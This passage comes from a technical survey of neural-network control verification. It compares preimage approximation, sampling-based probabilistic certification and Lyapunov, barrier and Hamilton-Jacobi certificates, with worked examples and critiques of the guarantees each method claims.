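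Input splitting usually needs far fewer polytopes than neuron splitting when there are few inputs, because one cut can make many neurons linear at once. On a small part of the pole-balancing domain, input splitting needed 3 polytopes, while neuron splitting needed 106. For an image with 784 pixels, trying every possible input cut takes too much memory and time, so the digit task uses neuron splitting.

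In the digit task, the domain contains every image made by adding limited noise to the pixels of one image, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. The preimage contains the noisy versions that the network still classifies correctly. Raising the noise limit from 0.06 to 0.07 multiplies the volume of the domain by about 10^52, yet 40 polytopes covered 76% of the preimage at 0.07. Patches, where a few pixels can take any value, were harder. One polytope covered the whole preimage for a patch of 3 by 3 pixels in the centre, but for 4 by 4 pixels, 678 polytopes covered only 43% after more than eight minutes. Patches in the corner could be larger, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to central pixels having more influence on the output.

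For one pole-balancing domain, the verifier α,β-CROWN found after 7 seconds that the requirement does not hold everywhere, while PREMAP took 4 seconds to find two polytopes that cover 95% of the inputs where it does hold. For an image of a digit with noise up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN reached no verdict in 267 seconds, while PREMAP covered the whole domain with two polytopes in 3 seconds, "up to sampling error". In 784 dimensions, misclassified images can occupy so little volume that random samples never hit one, but an attacker does not choose noise at random. An estimated coverage of 100% therefore does not prove that the classification is robust.

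One of the quantitative properties that Zhang and colleagues verified concerns a spacecraft that is descending fast above its landing pad and should fire its main engine. Using PREMAP, they showed in 429 seconds that the network does so for at least 90% of the inputs in that domain. This is a weak guarantee for a craft about to hit the ground, because the remaining 10% of inputs are undecided.

PREMAP2 is at least ten times faster than PREMAP on control tasks when both split on neurons. It chooses which neurons to split by how much looseness their relaxation adds, tightens the bounds of earlier layers after each split, and draws new samples when a region has too few left. For patches on traffic signs, house numbers and other small images, it completed three times as many non-trivial cases as PREMAP within ten minutes. It also handles convolutional networks, the usual type for images, which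 have many more neurons to split.

Another approach is to design the predictor so that its preimages are easy to write down. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, use functions of the form

*F*(*x*) = the minimum over *r* of β*ᵣ* + φ*ᵣ*(*dᵣ*(*x*)),

where *dᵣ* is a distance from a learned centre and φ*ᵣ* is an increasing function, possibly a neural network. The inputs with *F*(*x*) ≤ *g* then form a union of ellipsoids, one around each centre with β*ᵣ* ≤ *g*. For example, if *F*(*x*) is the smaller of |*x* − 1| and 0.5 + |*x* − 4|, the inputs with *F*(*x*) ≤ 1 are [0, 2] and [3.5, 4.5]. The region is exact for the learned predictor only. If *F* predicts a risk from operating conditions, the true risk inside the region may still exceed the limit.

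### From inputs to the closed loop

In the pole-balancing task, the certified region shows where the controller pushes left, but not whether the pole stays up.

The share of complying inputs can also be a poor guide to how often the running system breaks the requirement. Suppose that inflows between 0.39 and 0.41 damage the valve of the earlier water tank, which loses 0.4 units per step. The toy controller commands such an inflow only at levels between 0.39 and 0.41 and between 0.59 and 0.61, so 96% of its inputs comply. But every tank that starts above 0.4 settles at a level of 0.6, where the inflow equals the loss of 0.4 per step and so stays in the damaging range. PREMAP2 lets the user weight some inputs more than others, but this helps only if the user knows which inputs the closed loop will visit.

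Marzari and colleagues suggest that a list of violating inputs could support a shield that blocks unsafe actions. But for a requirement on a single output, a shield can run the network on the current reading and check the command before passing it on. Knowing the region in advance is more useful for comparing networks, choosing new training data, or deciding what to do when sensor noise makes the true input uncertain. Even these uses are difficult with camera images, because a polytope in pixel space doesn't translate into distances or speeds that an operator could keep to.

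An input region supports a claim about the closed loop if an analysis of the plant has already established which commands are safe in each state, as in the aircraft game of Genin and colleagues. Another method is to include the plant in the function whose preimage is computed and work backwards one step at a time. For the tank, the preimage of "above 0" under *x* + *N*(*x*) − 0.4 is the set of levels from which the tank stays above 0 for one step, and the preimage of that set gives the levels from which it does so for two. Inner approximations keep their guarantee when chained this way, because a state that certainly leads into a certified set is safe for one more step. But each polytope in the target set needs its own preimage, so the number of polytopes can multiply with each step.

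*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) applies the idea to a separate network, called a certificate, that takes the state of the closed loop as input. The loop is safe if the certificate meets certain conditions at every state, so the preimage made up of states where a condition fails has to be empty. The training method searches approximately for such states to find where the certificate needs correcting. A separate formal verification of the finished certificate then provides the guarantee.

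## Regions estimated from samples

For a large network, or a closed loop that runs for many steps, computing bounds can take too long or give bounds too loose to be useful. An alternative is random sampling, in which a program tests many random points in a box and accepts the box if none of them fails. This shows with high confidence that nearly all of the box is safe, but doesn't prove that all of it is. The method only requires running the system, so it works for networks of any size or type.

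### The rule for one box

Suppose a share *p* of the points in a box satisfy the requirement. A point drawn uniformly at random from the box satisfies it with probability *p*, and *n* independent points all satisfy it with probability *p*^*n*. If *p* is below *R*, this probability is below *R*^*n*. So if all *n* points satisfy the requirement, we can say with confidence 1 − *R*^*n* that at least a share *R* of the box does.

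The toy controller *N*(*x*) meets its required output of at least 0.3 on 80% of the box [0.25, 0.5]. The probability that ten random points in that box all meet the requirement is 11%, and for 100 points it is about 2 in 10 billion.

Marzari and colleagues take the rule from a 1942 result on *tolerance limits* by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Wilks showed that if *n* values are sampled from any distribution, then with confidence 1 − *R*^*n*, at least a share *R* of all further values will be no lower than the lowest one sampled.

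If the chance of error may be at most δ, the rule requires *n* ≥ ln δ / ln *R*. For *R* = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, this is 1,378.1, or 1,379 whole points. With many boxes, each is another chance for a bad one to slip through, so the joint confidence for *m* boxes is (1 − *R*^*n*)^*m*:

| Share that must comply | Points for one box | Points per box for 10,000 boxes together |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 688 | 1,604 |
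| 99.5% | 1,379 | 3,216 |
| 99.99% | 69,000 | 161,000 |
| 99.9999% | 6.9 million | 16.1 million |

All figures are for 99.9% confidence. They do not depend on the number of variables, which is the main advantage of sampling. Covering 10,000 boxes instead of one multiplies the points needed per box by only 2.3. However, establishing a higher safe share takes many more points, and no finite number of points can establish a share of 100%.

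The braking map can be used to check the rule. In each cell where 5,000 random simulations produced no crash, the rule implies that at least 99.67% of the combinations of starting state and image should be safe, with 99.9% joint confidence for all such cells. Akinwande and colleagues later proved that all but one of these cells are completely safe, which is consistent with the rule because it allows for rare crashes in the remaining cell.

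### Bisection with samples

ε-ProVe, the method of Marzari and colleagues, uses this rule as the test in a bisection:

1. Run the network on 3,500 random points in the box.
2. If all of them comply, accept the box as safe. If all of them fail, mark it unsafe.
3. Otherwise cut the box and test both parts, unless it has reached the minimum size.

A completely safe box always passes this test, even one like [0.625, 0.6875], which interval arithmetic could not prove safe for the toy controller. But the test can also wrongly pass a box that has a small unsafe part.

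ε-ProVe also uses the samples to decide where to cut, choosing the place that best separates complying points from failing ones. For one ACAS Xu network, this gave 2,462 regions in 27 seconds, while choosing at random which input to cut gave 22,853 regions in 4 minutes and 20 seconds.

| Network | Inputs | Regions | Accepted as safe | Safe share by another method | Time for ε-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
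| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1%, exact count | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.47% | 99.25%, a million samples | 26.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 22 | 845 | 52.95% | 55.93%, a million samples | 75.5 s |

Exact counting took hours even for the small network. Sampling the whole domain took under a second for the other two, but it does not locate the safe region. All three rows concern open-loop requirements.

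Marzari and colleagues also checked the accepted boxes of another two-input network with an exact counting method. Of 252 boxes, two contained failing inputs, which made up 0.03% of one box and 0.05% of the other. They compare these figures with a limit of 0.05%, but *R* = 99.5% allows 0.5%. Such pockets of failing inputs are to be expected, because 3,500 random points will all miss a pocket with 0.05% of a box's volume about one time in six, and a pocket with 0.01% of the volume 70% of the time.

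### Testing the theorem

The theorem behind ε-ProVe provides two guarantees that hold jointly with a chosen confidence. At most a fraction 1 − *R* of each accepted box is unsafe, and the accepted boxes cover at least a certain part of the true safe region.

The theorem bases the number of points only on the boxes that the program returns as safe or unsafe. But the program could wrongly accept a bad box in any test, and it also tests all the boxes that it later splits. If no box in a domain is more than 99% safe, every box accepted there is a mistake, even if the program returns only one. The confidence therefore has to cover every box tested.

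The correction requires few extra sample points. Marzari and colleagues allow at most 18 successive cuts, so the program could examine up to 524,287 boxes. In that worst case, 3,500 points per box give a joint confidence of 98.7% instead of 99.9%, and about 4,000 points per box restore the 99.9%. For maps that need fewer than about 41,000 tests, 3,500 points per box are enough.

A more serious problem is that the coverage guarantee requires *R* > 1 − ε^*d*, where *d* is the number of inputs and ε is the side of the smallest allowed box as a fraction of the domain's side. Otherwise, the program could mark a large box as unsafe because all its sampled points fail, even though it contains a safe box of the smallest allowed size.

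For the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, *R* = 99.5% requires ε to be greater than 0.347, so the program can halve each input's range only once. The theorem guarantees coverage only if the safe region consists of boxes at least 3ε wide, which here would be wider than the domain. It therefore gives no coverage guarantee for these networks.

A smaller ε doesn't help much. For ε = 1/16, *R* has to exceed 99.9999%, which takes about 17 million points per box if there are 10,000 boxes. Even if the safe region then consisted of boxes half as wide as the domain, the theorem would guarantee only 24% of it. In practice ε-ProVe does far better, with safe shares on average 1.3% below those from exact counts or plain sampling. This was measured on particular networks, though, and the safety guarantee for the accepted boxes does not depend on it.

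### Boxes proposed by decision trees

Bisection can produce thousands of small boxes, which are hard to interpret and can exhaust a computer's memory. RF-ProVe, the method of *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, looks for fewer and larger ones. It uses decision trees, which divide the domain by a series of questions such as "is the speed above 3?", so that each series of answers corresponds to a box:

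1. Run the network on 20,000 random inputs and note which of them comply.
2. Train many shallow trees on different random selections of these inputs.
3. Take every box that contains only complying inputs as a candidate.
4. Draw 1,379 new points in each candidate and keep it only if all of them comply.
5. Estimate on further random inputs how much of the preimage the kept boxes cover, and stop when they reach the target.

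The boxes may overlap, so a large box from one tree can cover an area that another tree has cut into pieces. On the two larger control tasks in the comparison, RF-ProVe needed far fewer boxes than ε-ProVe or PREMAP, which proves its regions safe:

| Task | Method | Regions | Share of preimage | Failing share of the region | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing a spacecraft | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | none | 85 s |
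| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Rejoining a lead aircraft | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | none | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The target was 75% for the first task and 90% for the second. Only RF-ProVe reached the 90% target. ε-ProVe had memory problems. The comparison did not include the faster PREMAP2.

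Step 4 needs fresh points because a tree places its cuts to keep failing points outside the box, so the points left inside are not an independent test of the box. Without fresh points, the failing share rose from 0.3% to about 3.5% on both tasks.

If a candidate box already contains 1,379 of the training points, RF-ProVe accepts it without drawing new ones, which weakens its guarantee. The tolerance rule does not cover these boxes, because the tree's edges were fitted to the same points. This affects only large boxes, with roughly 7% or more of the domain, and the extra runs would take little computation.

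The 99.9% confidence also applies to each box separately. The forests in the paper could produce up to 32,000 candidate boxes. For 99.9% confidence in all of them together, the program would need about 3,450 points in each box.

At these settings, RF-ProVe's coverage theorem guarantees nothing, like ε-ProVe's. It requires at least 1,379 training points in the smallest box, which with four inputs must then be about half as wide as the domain. It also assumes that the safe region is made of boxes three times as wide as that, which would be wider than the domain itself. But RF-ProVe doesn't need the theorem, because it measures its coverage on new samples.

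### Predicting the score between samples

The two methods above record only whether each point passes. The robustness score, which falsification tools use, measures how close a run comes to failure. If the score changes slowly across a box and every sampled run in it passes by a wide margin, a few runs may be enough to judge the whole box.

Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *PART-X*, model the score with *Gaussian processes*. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value at every untested point, together with an uncertainty that is zero at tested points and grows with the distance from them. Part-X fits a separate model in each box:

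- if even the lowest plausible score in the box is positive, the box counts as satisfying the requirement;
- if even the highest plausible score is negative, the box counts as violating it;
- otherwise the algorithm cuts the box, or leaves it undecided if it is already very small.

The algorithm chooses many of its test points where the model predicts low scores. It also keeps testing boxes it has already classified, mostly those with a higher predicted chance of failure, and reopens a box if new results contradict its label.

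Pedrielli and colleagues prove a lower bound on the probability that the wrongly classified volume stays within a set tolerance. Their proof assumes that the score is smooth within each part of the domain and that the parameters of the Gaussian processes are known. The bound is also very weak for realistic budgets. It is a product with one factor per classified box, and for a box with *n* points the factor is at most

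1 − (ln(1/α) + 2 ln *n* + 1)/*n*,

where α is a chosen significance level. If 5,000 simulations are spread evenly over 50 boxes and α is 0.05, each factor is at most 0.87 and the product is below 0.1%. The case for Part-X therefore rests mainly on how it performs in tests.

One of these tests used a model of an F-16 fighter with an automatic system that should pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground. The three variables were the initial roll, pitch and yaw angles. At each starting altitude, Pedrielli and colleagues ran Part-X 50 times with 5,000 simulations each, and compared it with the same number of random simulations:

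| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random runs that found a crash | Lowest altitude found by Part-X (ft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | −38.5 |
| 2,338.0 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 23 of 50 | 6 of 50 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 of 50 | none | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | none | none | 0.06 |

At 2,338.4 feet, all 250,000 random simulations passed. By the tolerance rule, we can be 99.9% confident that at most 0.0028% of the starting angles lead to a crash. Part-X estimated the share at about 0.0003% and still found crashes in four runs. Its directed search is better at finding a small crash region, but the tolerance rule can't use its points because they weren't drawn at random.

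Fan, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Verification of Autonomous Systems using Surrogate Models and Conformal Inference*, also predict the score, but their guarantee does not require the prediction model to be right. They map operating parameters and starting states, and test each region in this way:

1. Draw random parameter values in the region from a stated distribution, simulate each one and compute its score.
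2. Fit a prediction model to half of the results.
3. Compute the model's errors on the other half and sort them by size.
4. For a 95% guarantee with *k* errors, take the error at position 0.95(*k* + 1), rounded up, as the margin.
5. Call the region safe if the lowest predicted score minus the margin is positive, and unsafe if the highest predicted score plus the margin is negative. Otherwise split it.

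This method, *conformal inference*, works because the error at a new random point is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of old and new errors. A poor model has large errors, so it gives a wide margin and more undecided regions, but the 95% guarantee still holds.

The 95% is an average over all the samples that could have been drawn, including those for which the region would not have been called safe. If a region is called safe for only one sample in ten, up to half of it could fail in those cases without contradicting the guarantee. As with ε-ProVe, the guarantee covers what the program examines, and selecting only the favourable results can weaken it.

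Fan and colleagues required a learned lane-keeping controller to settle a car near the centre of the lane within two seconds. They classified 77.2% of the starting positions and angles as safe, 22.0% as unsafe and 0.8% as unknown. For the F-16's ground-collision system, in a different range of starting angles, they classified only 3.9% as safe and 96.1% as unsafe, and these results matched dense simulation poorly. They attribute this to the score varying too irregularly for their model. Their labelling rule made the match worse, because it counts a region at the minimum size as unsafe if it contains even one counterexample.

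A 95% guarantee takes at least 19 errors per region. In their tests with a simulated diabetes patient, Fan and colleagues ran 10 simulations per region, which left only five errors for the margin. Step 4 then calls for the error at position 0.95 × 6, which rounds up to 6, but there is no sixth error. Five errors can support a guarantee of at most 83%, although Fan and colleagues say that their method can give the required guarantee with any number of samples. For a patient with five meals a day, the method classified the whole parameter space as safe at the 95% level, but 6.6% of it was on the unsafe side in the reference simulations.

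### Enlarging a region during operation

A region computed in advance has to cover everything that might happen, but during operation only the states near the current one matter. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference to enlarge a certified region during a simulated drone race. A learned controller must overtake another drone and reach a gate first, without colliding or entering the other drone's downwash. The 12 state variables are the positions and velocities of both drones.

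Before the race, the method draws 158 pairs of nearby starting states and simulates each pair with the same commands. It records how far apart the two runs drift and treats the largest distance as the limit on drift. A starting state belongs to the global region if its simulated run succeeds with enough margin to allow for that much drift.

During the race, the learned controller flies freely inside the global region. Outside it, the method tries to add a local region:

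1. Find the nearest point on the border of the global region and put a ball around it.
2. Simulate the learned controller from 158 random states in the ball.
3. If any run fails, shrink the ball until it excludes the failures and go back to the second step with new states.
4. If all runs succeed, accept the ball.

If the drone is inside the accepted ball, the learned controller keeps flying. If not, a fallback controller steers towards the nearest accepted region.

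The stated guarantee is a risk of at most 10% with 99.9% confidence, for both the global and the local region. This understates the confidence for the local region. By the tolerance rule, a ball in which 10% of the states fail has a 6 in 100 million chance of passing 158 random tests. The program could therefore test 16,000 balls, and the guarantee would still hold for all of them together with 99.9% confidence. Smith and colleagues leave a guarantee for the whole repeated-shrinking procedure to future work, but counting all the balls tested in this way would provide one, because each ball is tested on new states.

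The guarantee for the global region is less well supported. The 158 pairs are enough to limit the drift at one time step, but the limits must hold at every step for a run to be safe. The method simulates 30 steps, which require about 740 pairs by the same formula. The formula is cautious, so the true risk may still be below 10%, but 158 pairs are too few to support the stated guarantee. Drawing more would be easy, since this computation took less than a second.

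In 500 simulated races, the method succeeded more often than the other controllers in the comparison. It is not yet fast enough to run in real time, because the drone needs a new command every 100 milliseconds and computing one took 126 milliseconds on average on a powerful workstation.

### What "certified" means for a sampled region

Several of these papers call their regions safe or certified in a weaker sense than papers on proofs do. A proof covers every point in the region, while a region estimated from samples may contain a limited volume of unsafe inputs. The 2026 survey by Marzari and colleagues makes the same distinction between formal and probabilistic guarantees, and lists rare failures over long runs as an open problem.

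A failing pocket with little volume can still be wide. In five dimensions, a box whose sides are 35% as long as those of the whole region has only 0.5% of its volume. In the 12 dimensions of the drone race, a box with sides 82% as long has less than 10% of the volume. So even if at most 10% of the region fails, the failing part can extend across most of the range of every variable.

The limit on the pocket's share holds for points drawn from the sampling distribution, which is uniform in most of these methods, whereas the states a system meets in real operation are rarely uniformly distributed. If no state is more than *c* times as likely in operation as in sampling, the chance of being in the pocket is at most *c*(1 − *R*). For example, if a system spends all its time evenly spread over 1% of a uniformly sampled certified box, *c* is 100, and a permitted failing share of 0.5% allows a failure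 rate of up to 50%. Smith and colleagues say that their bounds apply to the states they sampled and not to those the drone meets in flight.

An engineer who knows what distribution of states to expect in use can sample from that instead, as Fan and colleagues' method allows. But the controller partly determines which states the system visits, so retraining it may change the distribution. The samples must also show how the system behaves in use, which is doubtful if the system can recognise when it is being tested.

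None of these bounds applies when someone deliberately chooses the input. An attacker would search for the pocket of unsafe inputs, much as Part-X found crashes at an altitude where 250,000 random simulations had found none. In the drone race, the opponent controls half of the state variables. Smith and colleagues assume that it flies fast towards the gate under a fixed control law, so their percentages don't apply to an opponent that tries to cause a collision. A worst-case proof would cover such an opponent if it allowed for every manoeuvre the opponent can make.

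## Regions built from Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and reachability values

A proof of safety for unlimited time needs an invariant set, which engineers usually find with a *certificate function*. This function assigns a number to every state. Engineers choose a threshold for that number and prove that no single step of the closed loop can move a state from the permitted side to the other side. The same argument applies to every later step, so the states on the permitted side form an invariant set.

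### Lyapunov functions

A *Lyapunov function* *V* is like a measure of energy that falls at every step. It is zero at an equilibrium, a state in which the closed loop remains, and positive everywhere else. The states with *V* below some level *c* form a *sublevel set*. If *V* falls at every state in this set except the equilibrium, a run that starts in the set converges to the equilibrium and never leaves the set, because leaving would require *V* to rise. The sublevel set is therefore an inner approximation of the *region of attraction*, which consists of all starting states whose runs converge to the equilibrium.

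Take a closed loop with one state variable *x*, whose next value is

*x*⁺ = *x*(0.5 + *x*²),

and let *V* = *x*². One step multiplies *V* by (0.5 + *x*²)², so *V* falls exactly when 0.5 + *x*² is below 1, which means |*x*| below about 0.707. A run from 0.70 continues with 0.693 and 0.679 and goes to zero. A run from 0.72 continues with 0.733 and 0.761, and passes 1 at the fifth step.

With a trained network in the loop, nobody can solve the inequality by hand. But a verifier can test whether *V* falls everywhere below a given level, and bisection then finds the highest level that passes. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, start from an estimate of the level, multiply or divide it by a fixed factor until the verdict changes, and then halve the interval between the last success and the last failure. Starting at 0.3 with a factor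 of 2, the example gives:

| Level *c* tested | Does *V* fall everywhere below it? |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | yes |
| 0.6 | no |
| 0.45 | yes |
| 0.525 | no |
| 0.4875 | yes |
| 0.50625 | no |
| 0.496875 | yes |

The certified region after seven tests is *x*² < 0.4969, and the true limit is 0.5. Bisection suits this problem because sublevel sets are nested, so if one level passes, all lower levels would pass too.

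Many papers also require *V* to fall by at least a fraction κ at every step, which guarantees a minimum speed of convergence. With κ = 0.1, the condition in the example becomes (0.5 + *x*²)² ≤ 0.9, and the region shrinks to *x*² < 0.449.

### Barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi values

Safety alone doesn't require convergence. A car on a race track has to stay on the track, but it should not settle at one point. A *barrier function* *h* guarantees only that the state stays in the region where *h* ≥ 0, which must not contain any forbidden state. In continuous time, the usual condition is

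d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, for some α > 0.

It lets *h* fall, but ever more slowly as *h* approaches zero, so *h* never becomes negative.

For the idealised braking car, *h* = *d* − *v*²/16 is the distance left to the obstacle after full braking. While the car brakes fully, *d* falls at the rate *v* and *v* falls at 8 metres per second squared, so d*h*/d*t* = −*v* + (2*v*/16) × 8 = 0. Controller A, which always brakes, therefore never leaves the region *h* ≥ 0. Controller B holds its speed until the last 10 metres, so until then *h* falls at the rate *v*. At 20 metres per second, *h* reaches zero 25 metres from the obstacle and keeps falling, so the condition fails at the last point where braking could still prevent the crash.

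*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* computes the best such function instead of guessing one. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines it using a function *ℓ*(*x*) that measures the distance to the forbidden states and is negative inside them. The *value* of a state for a time *t* is the smallest *ℓ* reached within that time when the controller chooses commands that make this minimum as large as possible. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the obstacle and moving at 20 metres per second. After one second of full braking it has 4 metres left, so its value for *t* = 1 is 4. It hits the obstacle after 1.38 seconds, and because it needs 25 metres to stop, its value for unlimited time is 20 − 25 = −5. For this car, the unlimited-time value is the same function as the barrier function above.

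| Function | Region | Guarantee | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyapunov function | *V* < *c* | the state stays in the region and converges to the equilibrium | unlimited |
| Barrier function | *h* ≥ 0 | the state stays in the region | unlimited |
| Hamilton-Jacobi value for time *t* | value ≥ 0 | some controller avoids the forbidden states, and outside the region none can | *t* |
| Hamilton-Jacobi value for unlimited time | value ≥ 0 | some controller avoids them, and outside the region none can | unlimited |

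Only the Hamilton-Jacobi values also show which states outside the region are unsafe, because a negative value means that no controller can avoid the forbidden states for the whole period. But a Hamilton-Jacobi value describes what *some* controller could do, which may differ from what the trained network does. The same is true of a *control* barrier function, a variant that requires only that a suitable command exists in each state. For example, at 60 metres and 20 metres per second the car has a value of 35, so some controller could avoid a crash, but controller B still crashes from there. To certify a trained network, an engineer must either put the network's own commands into the condition or let a safety filter override them during operation.

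Computing the reachability value means solving a differential equation over the whole state space, normally on a grid. For the five-variable race car in Wang and colleagues' running example, a grid with 100 points per variable would have 10 billion points. They recommend this numerical method for systems with few variables and known equations, because it comes closest to the largest possible safe set. Barrier functions derived by hand take almost no computation, but limits on the commands make them harder to design. Wang and colleagues recommend learned functions for systems with many variables, and reinforcement learning when the system is available only as a black box. However, a learned function is only a candidate until someone has verified its condition at every state.

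### Checking the condition over a box

Verifiers that compute bounds on networks work on boxes, and a sublevel set is usually not a box. One way around this is to prove that *V* falls everywhere in a box and then take the largest sublevel set that fits inside, as Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) do in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*. Yang and colleagues object that this requires *V* to fall even at states outside the final region. When they trained a drone controller to meet this requirement, their search could always find counterexamples, so no proof was possible.

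They put the level into the condition instead. For every state *x* in the box, one of two things must hold:

- *V*(*x*) ≥ *c*, so the state lies outside the region and does not matter;
- *V* falls by at least the fraction κ, and the next state is still in the box.

The certified region is then the part of the box with *V* < *c*. In the one-variable example with *c* = 0.45 and κ = 0, by symmetry it is enough to check *x* from 0 to 1. Bounding *V* and the factor 0.5 + *x*² on each piece, and halving the pieces that remain unsettled, gives:

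| Piece | Bound | Result |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 0.5] | factor at most 0.75 | *V* falls |
| [0.5, 0.625] | factor at most 0.891 | *V* falls |
| [0.625, 0.6875] | factor at most 0.973 | *V* falls |
| [0.6875, 0.75] | *V* at least 0.473 | outside the region |
| [0.75, 1] | *V* at least 0.563 | outside the region |

With several state variables, the procedure is the same. The verifier treats the controller, the plant and *V* as one function of the state, bounds how much *V* can change in one step from any state in a box, and splits any box where the bound is inconclusive. Because it analyses only one step, errors do not accumulate.

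A general verifier bounds the difference *V*(*x*⁺) − *V*(*x*), which is zero at the equilibrium, so a decrease is hard to prove nearby. On [0, 0.1], *V* lies between 0 and 0.01 before the step and between 0 and 0.0026 after it, so interval arithmetic cannot rule out a rise of up to 0.0026. Halving the interval repeatedly leaves the same problem in the piece that touches zero. Linear bounds help, but Ledesma Martin and Pauli still leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium unchecked. They point out that this can give only *practical stability*, meaning that runs end up near the equilibrium but may not converge to it.

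For safety, it can be enough for *V* to fall only between a low level *c*₁ and a high level *c*₂. A continuous-time theorem by Li and colleagues shows that both sublevel sets are then invariant and that every run from the larger one enters the smaller one in finite time. If the region touches a face of the box, the theorem also requires the state to move inwards there, so that no run leaves through that face.

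A region can be larger if it is allowed to touch the faces of the box. Yang and colleagues give the example of two variables that each shrink by 10% per step, with *V* = *x*₁² + *x*₂² and a box from −1 to 1 in each variable. No run that starts in the box leaves it. The largest sublevel set of *V* inside the box is a circle with an area of 3.14, while their condition certifies the whole box, which has an area of 4.

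### Training the controller and the certificate together

If a proof fails, the controller may be bad, *V* may be unsuitable, or the bounds may be too loose. Recent methods train the controller and *V* together, so that each can adapt to the other. *Counterexample-guided synthesis* is the more common approach. In the version of Yang and colleagues, it runs as follows:

1. Estimate the level *c* from the lowest values of *V* on the surface of the box.
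2. Start from many random states and follow the gradient towards states that break the condition.
3. Add these counterexamples to the training data, and adjust both networks to remove them.
4. At the same time, lower *V* at chosen states that the region should include.
5. Repeat, enlarging the box along the way. When the search finds no more counterexamples, run the verifier and bisect on *c*.

Without the fourth step, training could meet the condition by making *V* so large everywhere that the region almost vanishes. Earlier methods called an exact solver in every round to find counterexamples. Yang and colleagues showed that a fast gradient search is enough, so the slow proof is needed only at the end.

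They also certified controllers that do not receive the full state, including one for a drone that moves in a vertical plane and measures distances along six laser rays. A second network estimates the state, and the proof must cover every combination of state and estimation error, which raises the number of variables to eight.

Removing counterexamples does not make a network easy to verify, because the verifier works with bounds and the training never sees them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on the bounds themselves. Their method, CT-BaB, keeps a list of boxes that together cover the domain:

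1. For each box, compute an upper bound on how badly any state in it can break the condition.
2. Adjust the controller and *V* to lower these bounds. This is possible because the bounds change smoothly enough with the networks' weights to have gradients.
3. Halve every box whose bound still allows a violation, along the variable that reduces the loss most.
4. After training, give the list of boxes to the verifier as a starting point.

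Shi and colleagues compare the volumes of the resulting regions with those of Yang and colleagues and of a 2023 method by Wu and colleagues. The last column divides the CT-BaB volume by the volume of the box in which they searched:

| System | State variables | Wu and colleagues | Yang and colleagues | CT-BaB | CT-BaB, share of box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 53.3 | 239 | 505 | 88% |
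| Vehicle following a path, wide steering limits | 2 | 14.4 | 18.3 | 20.8 | 58% |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 0.037 | not available | 1.35 | 8% |
| Planar drone | 6 | not available | 3.29 | 54.4 | 1% |
| Planar drone with laser sensor | 8 | not available | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1% |

The volumes combine metres, radians and speeds, so they can be compared only within a row. As with the motor-driven link, they also differ far more than the widths do. The 164-fold gain in volume over Yang and colleagues in the last row corresponds to a region only 1.9 times as wide in each direction, and a region that fills 1% of a six-dimensional box is on average almost half as wide as the box. Each box may also include states that no controller could handle, so a small share does not necessarily mean a poor certificate.

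Verification took 49 seconds for the six-variable drone, compared with 1.1 hours for Yang and colleagues' smaller region. For the eight-variable drone, it took 0.8 hours instead of 8.9 hours. Li and colleagues report a smaller speedup for the six-variable drone, saying that certified training made verification five times faster.

The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables. The pendulum in the first row needed 68,686 boxes in training, and the verifier examined only 12 more. The eight-variable drone needed 20 million in training, of which 94% passed without further cutting, and the verifier examined another 2.7 billion. Without the boxes from training, the verifier had not finished the drone after 12 hours. Both groups name the number of state variables as the main limit of their methods.

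Faulty code can also invalidate a certificate. Yang and colleagues found that the software of Wu and colleagues skipped parts of the box for a six-variable model of a vertical-takeoff aircraft. After they fixed the error, training did not produce a valid certificate. CT-BaB later produced one for the same system.

### Later methods

The methods above search in a box that the engineer chooses, and a box of the wrong size gives a small region or none. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* lets the box grow during training. The method relies on a theorem by Zubov, which describes a function that is below 1 exactly in the region of attraction and approaches 1 at its border. One such function adds up the state's distance from the equilibrium over the whole run and maps the total to the range from 0 to 1. If a run never converges, the total is infinite and the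 function equals 1.

A network that learns this function therefore also learns where the border is. The training draws states from both sides of the border and expands the box to include the farthest points that converging runs reach. A round of counterexample-guided training then makes the result verifiable. The resulting regions had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. On systems that it could verify, the extended α,β-CROWN was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general solver for nonlinear formulas. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), dReal ran for more than an hour without an answer in two of four trials on a pendulum, while the paper's own method verified its pendulum functions in about a second.

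Ledesma Martin and Pauli enlarge the region after training. They first prove that *V* falls in a box around the equilibrium, then extend the box by one ring at a time and check only the new ring, with no retraining. One of their network types also guarantees that

μ²|*x*|²/2 ≤ *V*(*x*) ≤ ν²|*x*|²/2,

for chosen numbers μ and ν, so *V* is positive by construction and the verifier need not check that. The price is a limit on the region's shape. With ν = 3μ, the region can extend at most three times as far in one direction as in another.

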